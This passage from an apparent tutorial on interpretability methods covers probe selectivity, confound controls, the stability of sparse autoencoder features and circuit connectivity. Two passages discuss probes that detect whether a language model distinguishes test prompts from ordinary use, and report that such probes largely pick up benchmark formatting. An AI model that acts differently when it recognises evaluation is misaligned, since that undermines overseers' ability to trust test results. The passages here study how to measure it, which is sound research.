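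Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so a probe there gains more from memorising words. They leave open which layer represents part of speech better. I think they are right to, because a layer's selectivity can rise just because the layer has lost information about word identity.

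### Word properties by layer

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, made selectivity the main outcome of a large study. They looked for 58 properties of words, including frequency, concreteness and emotional tone, in every layer of ten transformers. Five were encoders, which read a whole text at once, and five were decoders, which process each token using only the tokens before it. For each property and layer, they fitted ridge regressions on samples of 4,000 words and measured R², the share of the variation explained, on held-out words. Then they shuffled the values among the words, repeated the procedure, and computed

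selectivity = R²(real values) − R²(shuffled values)

By selectivity, the final layer was never the best layer for reading any property in any model. Properties such as frequency were most readable in earlier layers, and emotional and sensory properties in later ones. In decoders, the last fifth of the layers contained few of the best layers by either measure, with 0.86% by selectivity and 0.52% by raw R². In encoders, the choice of measure mattered much more, as the last fifth contained 7.41% of the best layers by selectivity but 29.66% by raw R².

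I doubt that raw scores overrate the late layers of encoders. The R² on shuffled values ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. A negative R² means that the predictions are worse than always guessing the average, and subtracting it to get selectivity raises every score. For example, a layer with a raw R² of 0.40 and a shuffled R² of −0.20 has a selectivity of 0.60.

This control also differs from Hewitt and Liang's because each word appears only once in the data, so the held-out words are always new and memorising words can't help. The shuffled score reflects how much fitting noise worsens the regression's predictions, and layers where it worsens them more get a larger boost in selectivity. Raw R² on held-out words already includes this effect, so it seems the safer guide to where a property is most readable.

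Tikhomirova and Wulff also warn that many of the properties they study are correlated. For instance, common words tend to be familiar and learned early in life. Shuffling cannot separate such properties, because it breaks the link between the activations and all of them at once.

The constructed example has the same problem. With the threshold at 0, h₃ scores 90% on the real labels and about 50% on random ones, so its probe selectivity is about 40 points. That is close to h₁'s 47.7 points, even though h₃ follows the wrong noun. A control task guards against memorisation, but finding a confound requires different data.

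### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in the property of interest and as little else as possible. "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" differ in the number of the subject, but the nearest noun is the same. From the first to the second, h₁ rises by 2 on average, h₂ rises by exactly 2, and h₃ doesn't change. If "cabinet" becomes "cabinets" instead, only h₃ changes.

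Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used such pairs to look for grammaticality in 25 models. One pair is "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". They used the difference of means as their probe direction and added several controls.

A probe might learn that certain words appear more often in the ungrammatical sentences, so Li and Kim subtracted from each activation the average for the same token. They also tested probes just before the point where a sentence becomes ungrammatical. The two sentences of a pair may already differ in wording there, but neither contains an error yet, so a good probe should not be able to tell them apart. Accuracy at that point ranged from 2.62 points below to 1.65 points above that of probes with shuffled labels. Li and Kim therefore counted a probe as successful at other points only if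 it beat the shuffled-label probes by at least 5 points.

They also reasoned that a direction for grammaticality should transfer from one grammatical rule to another, but not to properties that merely accompany grammaticality, such as how plausible a sentence is. The probes did transfer across many rules and, to some degree, across languages. Li and Kim conclude that other properties of the sentences cannot fully explain the result, but those properties could still explain part of it.

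*Probes and Validity* describes another control for syntax probes, which replaces the content words with invented ones. A probe does much worse on this control if it relied on which meanings usually go together.

Matched pairs rule out only the differences they are matched on. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for a direction that separates prompts written to test a model from prompts in ordinary use. It builds the direction from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task and matching style, length and topic, and argues that unrelated features are therefore unlikely to explain the separation. But the test prompts may explicitly mention a benchmark or a test, and a direction that represents only such mentions would separate those pairs just as well.

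### The valence flip test

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, used groups of three prompts to check whether models respond to emotional valence (whether news is good or bad) or only to the topic. In one group, the speaker gets into a PhD programme, is rejected from it, or merely receives an email about it. The 100 groups covered academia, careers and personal life.

The score is the average log-probability of next words such as "congratulations" and "wonderful" minus that of words such as "sorry" and "noted". Each gap is the score after the good or bad news minus the score after the neutral prompt. A group passes if good news gives a positive gap and bad news gives a negative one. If the model responded only to the topic, both gaps would have the same sign.

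| Model | Good news has the right sign | Bad news has the right sign | Both do (flip rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 88% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 92% | 86% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 95% | 85% |

Venkatesh compares the flip rates with a chance level of 50%, which is too high. Two independent random guesses would both be right 25% of the time, and a model that gave the same response to both kinds of news would never pass. The results are therefore further above chance than the paper suggests. However, the flip rates are almost exactly the product of the two columns before them (for example, 0.79 × 0.88 ≈ 0.70), so they add little to the separate accuracies.

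The test makes topic a poor explanation, but the models could still be responding to individual words, because "accepted" and "rejected" differ as words as well as in valence. The test also measures the models' output, so it shows that these models distinguish good news from bad, but not that any particular direction does. One could test a candidate direction similarly by checking whether its readings for good and bad news fall on opposite sides of the neutral reading.

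### Balanced designs and changed confounds

Another approach is to collect equal numbers of examples for every combination of the property z and the confound c, which makes c independent of z. In the constructed example, the subject and the nearest noun can each be singular or plural, so each of the four combinations gets the same number of sentences. A stricter test uses only sentences where the two nouns differ in number, so that c is always the opposite of z.

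| Coordinate | Ordinary sentences | Balanced set | c always opposite to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| h₂ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| h₃ | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| h₄ | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The accuracy of h₃ falls to chance on the balanced set, while h₁ and h₂ keep theirs. Most real candidates are less clear-cut, because a probe can mix the property with its confound. Suppose we train a logistic regression on h₁ and h₃ alone, using plenty of ordinary sentences. It finds the log-odds that the subject is plural:

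8h₁ + 2.2h₃

This probe is right 98.8% of the time on ordinary sentences, which is better than h₁ alone. Its accuracy falls to 96.1% on the balanced set and to 92.7% when c is always opposite to z, both worse than h₁ alone. Using the confound therefore improves accuracy as long as the test data contain the same correlation as the training data, which a random held-out split guarantees.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found a much larger drop in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Researchers usually train probes for evaluation awareness on benchmark questions and ordinary chat prompts. These differ in format as well as purpose, since benchmark questions often have lettered options or another fixed layout. To separate format from purpose, Devbunova had another model rewrite chat prompts as benchmark questions, and used the opening lines of conversations from a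 dialogue benchmark as evaluation prompts in a casual format.

She then trained one probe on the usual contrast and another on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled "evaluation".

| Prompts | Usual training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0% | 100% |
| Chat prompts | 0% | 0% |
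| Chat prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe with the usual training had learned to recognise the format. Prompt length doesn't explain the result, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark and chat prompts used in training. Formal language doesn't explain it either, because the probe almost never labelled chat prompts as evaluation when they were rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout. An early version of the rewritten prompts sometimes contained answers that the rewriting model had filled in. Removing these answers raised the share labelled "evaluation" from 55–70% to 94–95%, so they had been hiding part of the effect.

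I am less convinced by Devbunova's conclusion that the balanced probe learned the underlying concept. The opening line of a dialogue contains no obvious sign that it comes from a test, so the probe may have learned to tell one dataset's conversations from another's. Both probes also labelled all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use. Those prompts may resemble real harmful requests, but a probe that detects evaluation in general should presumably have caught some.

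Balancing also usually means discarding data, and a probe may do worse simply because it has fewer examples. *Fresh in memory* (2025) controls for this when testing probes that distinguish datasets a model learned from at different stages of training. It balances the data on seven statistics of the model's logits at once and compares the result with discarding examples at random. Balancing lowered the probes' performance more than random removal did at only two of the last ten token positions, so those statistics cannot explain most of what the probes detect.

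### Hard negatives

Sometimes a researcher doesn't know which confound to balance. This is common with sparse autoencoder latents, which are labelled only after training. Testing a latent on hard negatives is a good way to check whether its label is wrong. Hard negatives are inputs that lack the claimed property but resemble inputs that have it.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents that seem to represent reasoning are selective for it. They compared worked solutions and other reasoning texts with general web text, and took the 100 latents whose activity differed most in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. By their definition, a real reasoning feature should be active on reasoning, stay inactive on other text that borrows its typical phrases, and stay active when the text is paraphrased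 with its reasoning intact.

They first inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each latent into ordinary web text. This noticeably activated 45–90% of the candidates, depending on the combination. That range is generous because it includes small effects and counts each latent's strongest result across several ways of inserting the tokens. In the three main models, 23–66% of the candidates showed large effects.

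For 248 of the remaining latents, a language model guessed what activated each one. It then had up to ten rounds to produce two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that activated the latent, and paraphrased reasoning that did not. None of the 248 qualified as a reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

They also give a reason to expect this from sparse autoencoders. Suppose reasoning text adds a fixed cue, such as the presence of "wait", with strength 1 along one direction. It also adds a varied part with about the same total strength, spread evenly over 100 other directions, so a typical coordinate of that part is only 0.1. A common sparsity penalty moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any coefficient smaller than that amount to exactly zero. If the amount is 0.2, the cue's coefficient falls to 0.8,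 while about 95% of the others become zero. The latent that best separates reasoning from other text will then be the one for "wait", even if the activation contains much more about the reasoning itself.

The search was persistent and the definition strict, so a search like this might find exceptions to many features with well-accepted labels. The result also concerns single latents, and a model could still represent reasoning across many of them. The counterexamples still undermine the label, since a latent for "We are given" may be highly selective for that phrase rather than for reasoning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out that the right controls depend on the claim, and that nobody should expect a feature for a particular word to stay active when that word changes.

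Writing counterexamples for every latent takes a lot of work. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) instead selects negative sentences by similarity, which makes overly broad descriptions easier to expose.

### Descriptions that fit several features

A description can pass these tests and still fail to pick out one feature. The same survey of sparse autoencoders mentions this problem, citing McCann's *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026). McCann reanalysed 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand in two language models. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents across 18 layers.

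Identifying one of 722 latents takes about 9.5 bits, and the label supplies 6.65 of them. The remaining 2.85 bits correspond to choosing among about seven latents.

The survey describes the test as checking whether an explanation also fits unrelated features, but most of the overlaps McCann found are probably between related ones. The fifteen most common labels all concern number or gender, and latents in successive layers may carry the same information forward. Some latents with the same label do differ. In the experts' notes, one "plural nouns" latent is active in algebra and another in several languages. McCann counted only identical labels as matches, which excludes labels that overlap in meaning, such as "plural nouns" and "plural subjects".

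The usual way to score a latent's description is to test whether a reader, typically another language model, can use it to predict when the latent is active. If two latents are active on the same texts and have the same description, they get the same score, so even a high score doesn't show that the description distinguishes them. McCann proposes comparing each latent with its closest neighbours. The reader sees one text that activates only the latent and one that activates only a neighbour, and uses the description to choose which one activates the latent. A score near 50% means that the description doesn't distinguish the two latents. McCann did not try this on real latents, but it is a useful extension of hard negatives because it takes the negatives from the model's other features.

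Even if a description fit one latent and no other, the model might not use that latent. In the constructed example, h₂ has the best possible selectivity but no effect on the output.

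## Stability: evidence from repeated fits

A candidate that passes the selectivity tests may still be the result of chance in one fit. Another batch of sentences or another random starting point might have produced a different direction that looked just as good. To check, researchers repeat the procedure with one thing changed and compare the results.

| What changes between fits | Mistaken explanation that agreement rules out |
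|---|---|
| Sample of data from the same source | Noise in these particular examples produced the direction |
| Random seed | The starting weights produced it |
| Prompt wording | It reflects one template, such as "[name] was born in 19" |
| Dictionary size | It appears only at the level of detail that one number of latents imposes |
| Training checkpoint | It is a passing state of the model's training |
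| Model | It is a quirk of one model |

Random seeds matter mainly for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The difference of class means involves no randomness once the data are fixed, and regularised logistic regression has a single best solution, so refitting either one with a new seed gives the same direction. SAE training has many local optima, and different starting weights can lead to different ones.

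### Comparing directions, subspaces and dictionaries

The cosine is enough to compare two directions in the same model. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so even 0.3 is far from chance. When one searches a dictionary of 16,384 directions for the closest match, the chance level rises to about 0.15. A cosine between directions from two different models is not meaningful because the models have unrelated coordinates, but one can correlate the directions' readings on the same texts.

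Some candidates are subspaces spanned by several directions. Principal angles compare two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂.

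Two fits can find the same subspace even when their individual directions differ. Suppose one fit returns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another returns (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71, 0). No direction from the first fit has a cosine above 0.71 with any direction from the second. But both pairs span the same plane, so both principal angles are 0.

Dictionaries pose a further problem because their latents come in no particular order. Latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which pairs up the latents before comparing them:

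PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) · max over one-to-one matchings of Σ |cos(aᵢ, b_match(i))|

Here n is the number of latents in each dictionary, and aᵢ and bⱼ are the latents' directions. The absolute value removes the effect of a direction's sign. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching without trying every one.

For example, two runs with three latents each might have these cosines:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
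|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| **a₂** | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0 |
| **a₃** | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Matching a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ gives the maximum total, 0.90 + 0.92 + 0.40 = 2.22, so the PW-MCC is 2.22 / 3 = 0.74. Matching the closest pair, a₁ and b₁, leaves a₂ with b₂ and gives a lower total of 0.95 + 0.50 + 0.40 = 1.85.

### A stable direction that points the wrong way

In the constructed example, h₁ and h₂ average +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, while h₃ averages +0.8 and −0.8. On the four candidate coordinates, the difference of class means is therefore

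(2, 2, 1.6, 0)

This direction is extremely stable. Two separate samples with 1,000 sentences of each kind typically give directions with a cosine above 0.999. But its cosine with h₁, the coordinate that carries number to the output, is only

2 / √(2² + 2² + 1.6²) = 0.62

h₁ and h₂ each account for 38% of the direction's squared length, and the confound accounts for the other 24%. No later layer reads h₂. The OLS probe is just as stable, even though it uses only h₂ and has a cosine of 0 with h₁.

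More sentences from the same source don't help, since they repeat the same correlation between the subject and the nearest noun, but sentences from a different source can. On the balanced set, the difference of means becomes (2, 2, 0, 0), and its cosine with the original direction is 0.87. On sentences where the two nouns always differ in number, it becomes (2, 2, −2, 0), and the cosine falls to 0.43. The drop would alert a researcher to the confound, but h₂ keeps its full weight in all three directions.

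Resampling would probably have revealed the problem with the birth-year probe that Emneby and colleagues fitted with OLS, because a new sample would have had different chance correlations. It would not have helped with their Markov model, because a second fit to the same complete set of sequences would have returned the same useless direction.

### How much of a dictionary recurs

Early reports on SAEs were encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found that its training runs were robust to the seed, though it compared only two seeds. The seed determined both the starting weights and the sample of text.

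Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reached a much less favourable result. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer's feed-forward output in the language model Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the starting weights. Each latent has encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They matched latents between the two SAEs once by encoder weights and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

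By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one of the nine.

Some of these unshared latents looked meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automatic test. The latent matched to it in the other dictionary was active on single characters inside longer words, and the two had an average cosine similarity of 0.10. A good description is therefore weak evidence that a latent will appear again in another fit.

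Song and colleagues argue that the pessimism is premature and that papers on SAEs should routinely report a consistency score. When features change between training runs, researchers have to label them again and can't easily replicate each other's findings. On Pythia-160M, their best SAEs reached a consistency score (PW-MCC) of 0.80.

The difference between the two measures does not fully explain the gap between an average cosine of 0.80 and a shared fraction of 42%. In one comparison by Song and colleagues, 83% of matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Their dictionaries were half as large and came from the residual stream, and they compared only decoder directions. They also chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is closer to an achievable score than to a typical SAE's score.

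They also found large differences within a dictionary. The 127 rarest latents had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most frequent. A language model rated the similarity of matched latents' descriptions out of 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

The two groups also disagree about which SAEs are most stable. A TopK SAE keeps only the k most active latents on each input, while a standard ReLU SAE penalises the total activity of its latents (an L1 penalty). Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent designs, but Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed more across repeated fits than TopK SAEs did.

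*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* supports Paulo and Belrose on this point. Its main experiment trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a latent had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other runs. The paper calls a latent stable if this figure is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. It then compared several designs, all with 16,384 latents:

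| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE was the most stable and reconstructed the activations least accurately. Song and colleagues' ranking may be partly due to the many rarely active latents in their standard SAEs, which lowered the average. Their advice to use TopK for consistency doesn't seem to hold in general.

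As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents in the TopK SAEs fell, then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable latents was much lower when SAEs were fitted to an untrained GPT-2, although many latents still had descriptions that scored well.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data instead of the seed. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and matched each one to an SAE trained on 500 million. The table shows the percentage of latents shared under Paulo and Belrose's definition.

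| Training activations | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs. Reconstruction was already fairly close to the reference at 5 million activations, so a dictionary can reconstruct well long before its individual latents stabilize.

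These percentages may be higher than independent runs would give. Ghosh and colleagues print three examples of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, such as 2782 and 2782. With tens of thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless the runs shared their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all started from the same seed, so matches between them may be partly due to that shared seed.

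### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even if every seed produced the same latents, a dictionary of a different size might produce different ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask whether SAEs find units that are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units).

Researchers tested the completeness of smaller SAEs by adding latents from larger ones. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Adding such latents usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information rather than just described it more coarsely. Adding latents that already had a close counterpart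 tended to make reconstruction worse, because the combined SAE counted the same information twice.

To test whether latents are atomic, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a first one. This "meta-SAE" represented each direction as a combination of about four directions from a set of 2,304 more basic ones. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, split into directions for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

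The evidence against completeness is the more convincing of the two. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts it found left out much of each latent. A direction that can be described as a sum may also act as a single unit in the model. But the experiments show that the list of features depends on the SAE size the researcher chose. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and picking the one that suits the task.

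### Why more data may not settle the direction

Fits sometimes disagree only because the training was too short or the sample too small. In other cases, several answers are compatible with the data and would remain so however much data were collected. A direction is identifiable if unlimited data would rule out every alternative.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* explains that a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that repeated fits will find the same features. Some differences between fits are harmless. Reordering the latents, or doubling the length of a direction and halving its activation, doesn't change the reconstruction, and matching latents by cosine similarity ignores both changes. Correlated or hierarchical properties cause more trouble because they can allow dictionaries with different content.

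Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose inputs are circles, squares or triangles, each coloured red, green or blue. Suppose the model stores colour and shape separately. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can reconstruct every activation using two latents at a time. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one at a time. Both fit perfectly, however many examples one collects. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-latent dictionary, even though the model does not store "blue square" as a unit.

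Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same latents as one trained on all of it, up to their order, under four conditions:

1. Both runs minimise the same objective on the same kind of data.
2. The average loss on each sample approaches the true expected loss as the sample grows.
3. Training gets close to the best solution for its sample.
4. All the best solutions for unlimited data contain the same features.

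A larger sample brings the second condition closer, but it can't make the fourth one true.

Song and colleagues use an existing theorem to argue that TopK SAEs can meet the requirement for a unique answer. The theorem assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most k directions, and that no two different sums of this kind coincide. The data must also be varied enough. The theorem guarantees that a suitable set of

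k × C(d, k)²

examples exists, where d is the size of the dictionary and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from d. For d = 16 and k = 3, this is 940,800 examples. In a synthetic test of that size, a TopK SAE matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97 after training on only 50,000, so the condition is much stricter than necessary. But for a realistic dictionary with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active, the formula gives about 10³⁶³. Real SAEs also leave a reconstruction error. The theorem shows that a unique answer is possible in principle, and offers no assurance about any SAE trained on a language model.

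Shi and colleagues reach a similar view of the wider theory. Its recovery guarantees depend on assumptions about how the activations arise, and a recognisable label on a latent is not evidence that those assumptions hold.

### Can an unstable direction be real?

Runs can disagree even when they recover the true features well. In another synthetic test, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents to represent 80 true features. The best match for each true feature had an average cosine of 0.95, but the PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77. When there are more latents than features, several directions can be reasonable matches for the same feature, and each run may learn different ones. The PW-MCC also includes all 160 latents, while the comparison with the true features includes only the best match for each feature.

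A second possibility is that the runs find the same subspace but divide it differently, as in the example of the two fits that span one plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tested this with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds nearly always recovered the 80. The features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although all 20 were real by construction.

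The unstable latents on GPT-2 show some of the same signs, so their instability is not pure noise. A classifier trained on one run to recognise them by their decoder directions worked almost as well on another. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents also accounted for other runs' unstable latents nearly as well as for that run's own.

The shared region is large, though. Its effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions the directions fill, was 59–65% of the total, or about 450–500 out of 768. A random subspace of 450 dimensions contains 59% of the squared length of an average direction, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. According to the paper, the synthetic model demonstrates a possible mechanism but doesn't prove that this mechanism produces every unstable latent.

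Unstable latents also seem to matter less individually. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for their lower activity, still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

According to *Understanding Language Models 2*, a recovered feature must be consistent across runs to count as more than a convenient visualisation. This is right for a claim to have found the only correct list of a model's features, since two different lists can't both be that list, but it is too strict for a claim about a single direction. Training a different SAE doesn't change the model, so if pushing activations along a direction changes the output, it does so even if no other seed would have found that direction.

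Instability removes the reason to prefer one direction over its neighbours in the same subspace. If the subspace recurs and is small, a researcher can treat the whole subspace as the candidate and apply the remaining tests to it. This is not much use for a region of 450 dimensions, which could hold many properties besides the one in the label.

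## Connectivity: evidence from weights and feature graphs

In the constructed example, h₂ does well on every test so far but has no effect on the verb, because no later part of the model reads it. A researcher with access to the weights can often discover this without changing any activations.

A direction is connected only if some earlier component adds to it and some later component responds to it. Researchers look for these links in the weights, which are the same for every input, or in the features that are active together on particular inputs.

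### Links in the weights

The simplest measure uses the output matrix, which converts the residual stream into logits. Each token has a vector u in this matrix. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, adding one unit of direction d just before the output changes the logit difference between tokens a and b by

d · (u_a − u_b)

Ranking the whole vocabulary by d · u gives the tokens that a direction promotes, a method known as the logit lens.

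The components inside a layer also have weights for reading and writing. An attention head's value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what it copies from an earlier token, and its query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine which token it copies from. The other main component of a layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with a read vector, applies a non-linear function, multiplies a fixed write vector by the result, and adds the product to the stream.

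| Link | Strength |
|---|---|
| From d at an earlier token to e at the current one, through an attention head | e · (W_O W_V d) |
| From d at the current token and d′ at an earlier one to how strongly the head attends | (W_Q d) · (W_K d′) |
| From d to an MLP neuron | w_read · d |
| From an MLP neuron to e | w_write · e |

Many models, including the Pythia family, also rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the attention link changes with the distance between the two tokens. In most recent models, each MLP neuron reads the input with two vectors and multiplies the results, so whether d raises or lowers the neuron's activation can depend on the rest of the input.

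In the constructed example, the readout weights of the four candidates are 2, 0, 1 and 4. So h₂ fails the connectivity test, and h₄ gets the highest score even though it is zero on every natural input. The unit-length direction with the strongest possible link to the output is (2, 0, 1, 4) divided by its length, 4.58. h₄ accounts for 76% of that direction's squared length, so searching for the best-connected direction would return a mostly dormant one. A score also needs a baseline. A random direction in the 768 coordinates would typically have a weight of about 0.17, positive or negative, so a weight of 0.1 would be no evidence of a link.

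### Normalisation and indirect paths

Before a component reads the residual stream r, most transformers rescale it. In the usual form, called layer normalisation, the component receives

γ ⊙ (r − mean(r)) / √(var(r) + ε) + β

where γ and β are learned vectors, ε is a tiny constant, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. One can absorb γ into the read weights. Subtracting the mean removes any part of a direction that is equal in all coordinates, however large its dot product with the read weights was. The division is harder to deal with because it depends on the input. If the standard deviation of r is 2 on one input and 10 on another, the same small push along d affects the component's input five times as much on the first. A large push also increases the standard deviation, which weakens everything else in the stream.

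Indirect paths are usually the bigger limitation. The product d · (u_a − u_b) covers only the direct path from the direction to the output. With 20 layers in between, each of which can either transform the signal or let it pass, there are 2²⁰ routes, or about a million. A direction in an early layer can have no direct link to any relevant token and still control the answer through later neurons. A zero therefore rules out a direction only if it covers every route. The zero for h₂ does, because the formula for L includes everything that later layers do.

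Superposition causes the opposite problem by leaving a small non-zero weight between nearly every pair of directions. Many of these weights have no effect because the features they connect are never active together.

### Links on particular inputs

To find out which links matter on a given input, researchers combine the weights with activations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which introduced attribution graphs, does this with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing one activation. Each feature therefore has a read vector and a write vector, and the transcoder can replace the MLP. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads at one layer and writes to several later ones.

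The method runs one prompt and fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they take on that prompt. Everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is then linear, and the edge from feature s to feature t is

activation of s × (write vector of s · J · read vector of t)

where J is the linear map that the fixed attention and normalisation produce. The edges into a feature, together with constants and the transcoders' errors, add up exactly to its input. The price is that the graph can't explain why a head attended to a particular token.

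Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compare two prompts instead, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Their nodes are SAE latents plus the SAEs' reconstruction errors. A node's importance is the change in the logit difference m when it takes its value from the other prompt. Since testing every node would be slow, they estimate this change from the gradient:

(slope of m with respect to the node) × (value on the other prompt − value on this one)

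For an edge from node u to node v, the corresponding estimate multiplies two slopes:

(slope of m with respect to v) × (slope of v with respect to u) × (change in u)

If u rises by 2, each unit of u adds 0.5 to v, and each unit of v adds 3 to m, then the edge from u to v has a value of 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.

The two approaches can produce different results even for the last step of the constructed example. The table uses the earlier sentence "The keys to the cabinet", where h₁ is 0.8, and the average effect of changing "key" to "keys".

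| Coordinate | Weight | Weight × value on "The keys to the cabinet" | Weight × change from "key" to "keys" |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h₃ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| h₄ | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Path that bypasses the layer | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both remove h₄, which ranked first by weights alone. The single-prompt column sums to L = 1.6 and shows that the nearest noun contributes towards "is". The comparison omits the nearest noun because "cabinet" is the same in both sentences.

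In the language model Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues kept about 100 nodes, fixed all others at their average values, and still retained most of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Gemma-2-2B needed about 500 nodes. These counts understate the size of the graphs, because a single error node can hold everything an SAE missed at one position, and removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The researchers also left the earliest third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because components there respond to specific words and the test sentences used different ones. The graph they examined in detail, for sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees", had 86 nodes and accounted for only 21% of the preference.

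### From plural nouns to plural verbs

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied the same behaviour in Pythia-70M but computed edges by swapping values. They took pairs of unfinished sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The man" or "The men" followed by "that the dog bites". In the plural sentence, they gave an upstream latent its value from the singular one and recorded how a downstream latent responded:

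strength = (value after the swap − plural value) / (singular value − plural value)

A strength of 0 means the downstream latent did not react, and 1 means it moved all the way to its singular value. Because the model runs normally after the swap, the strength includes the effects of normalisation and every indirect path. Solinsky and Pakhomov kept edges above 0.2, then deleted any direct edge that fell below 0.2 when they held the intermediate latents at their usual values.

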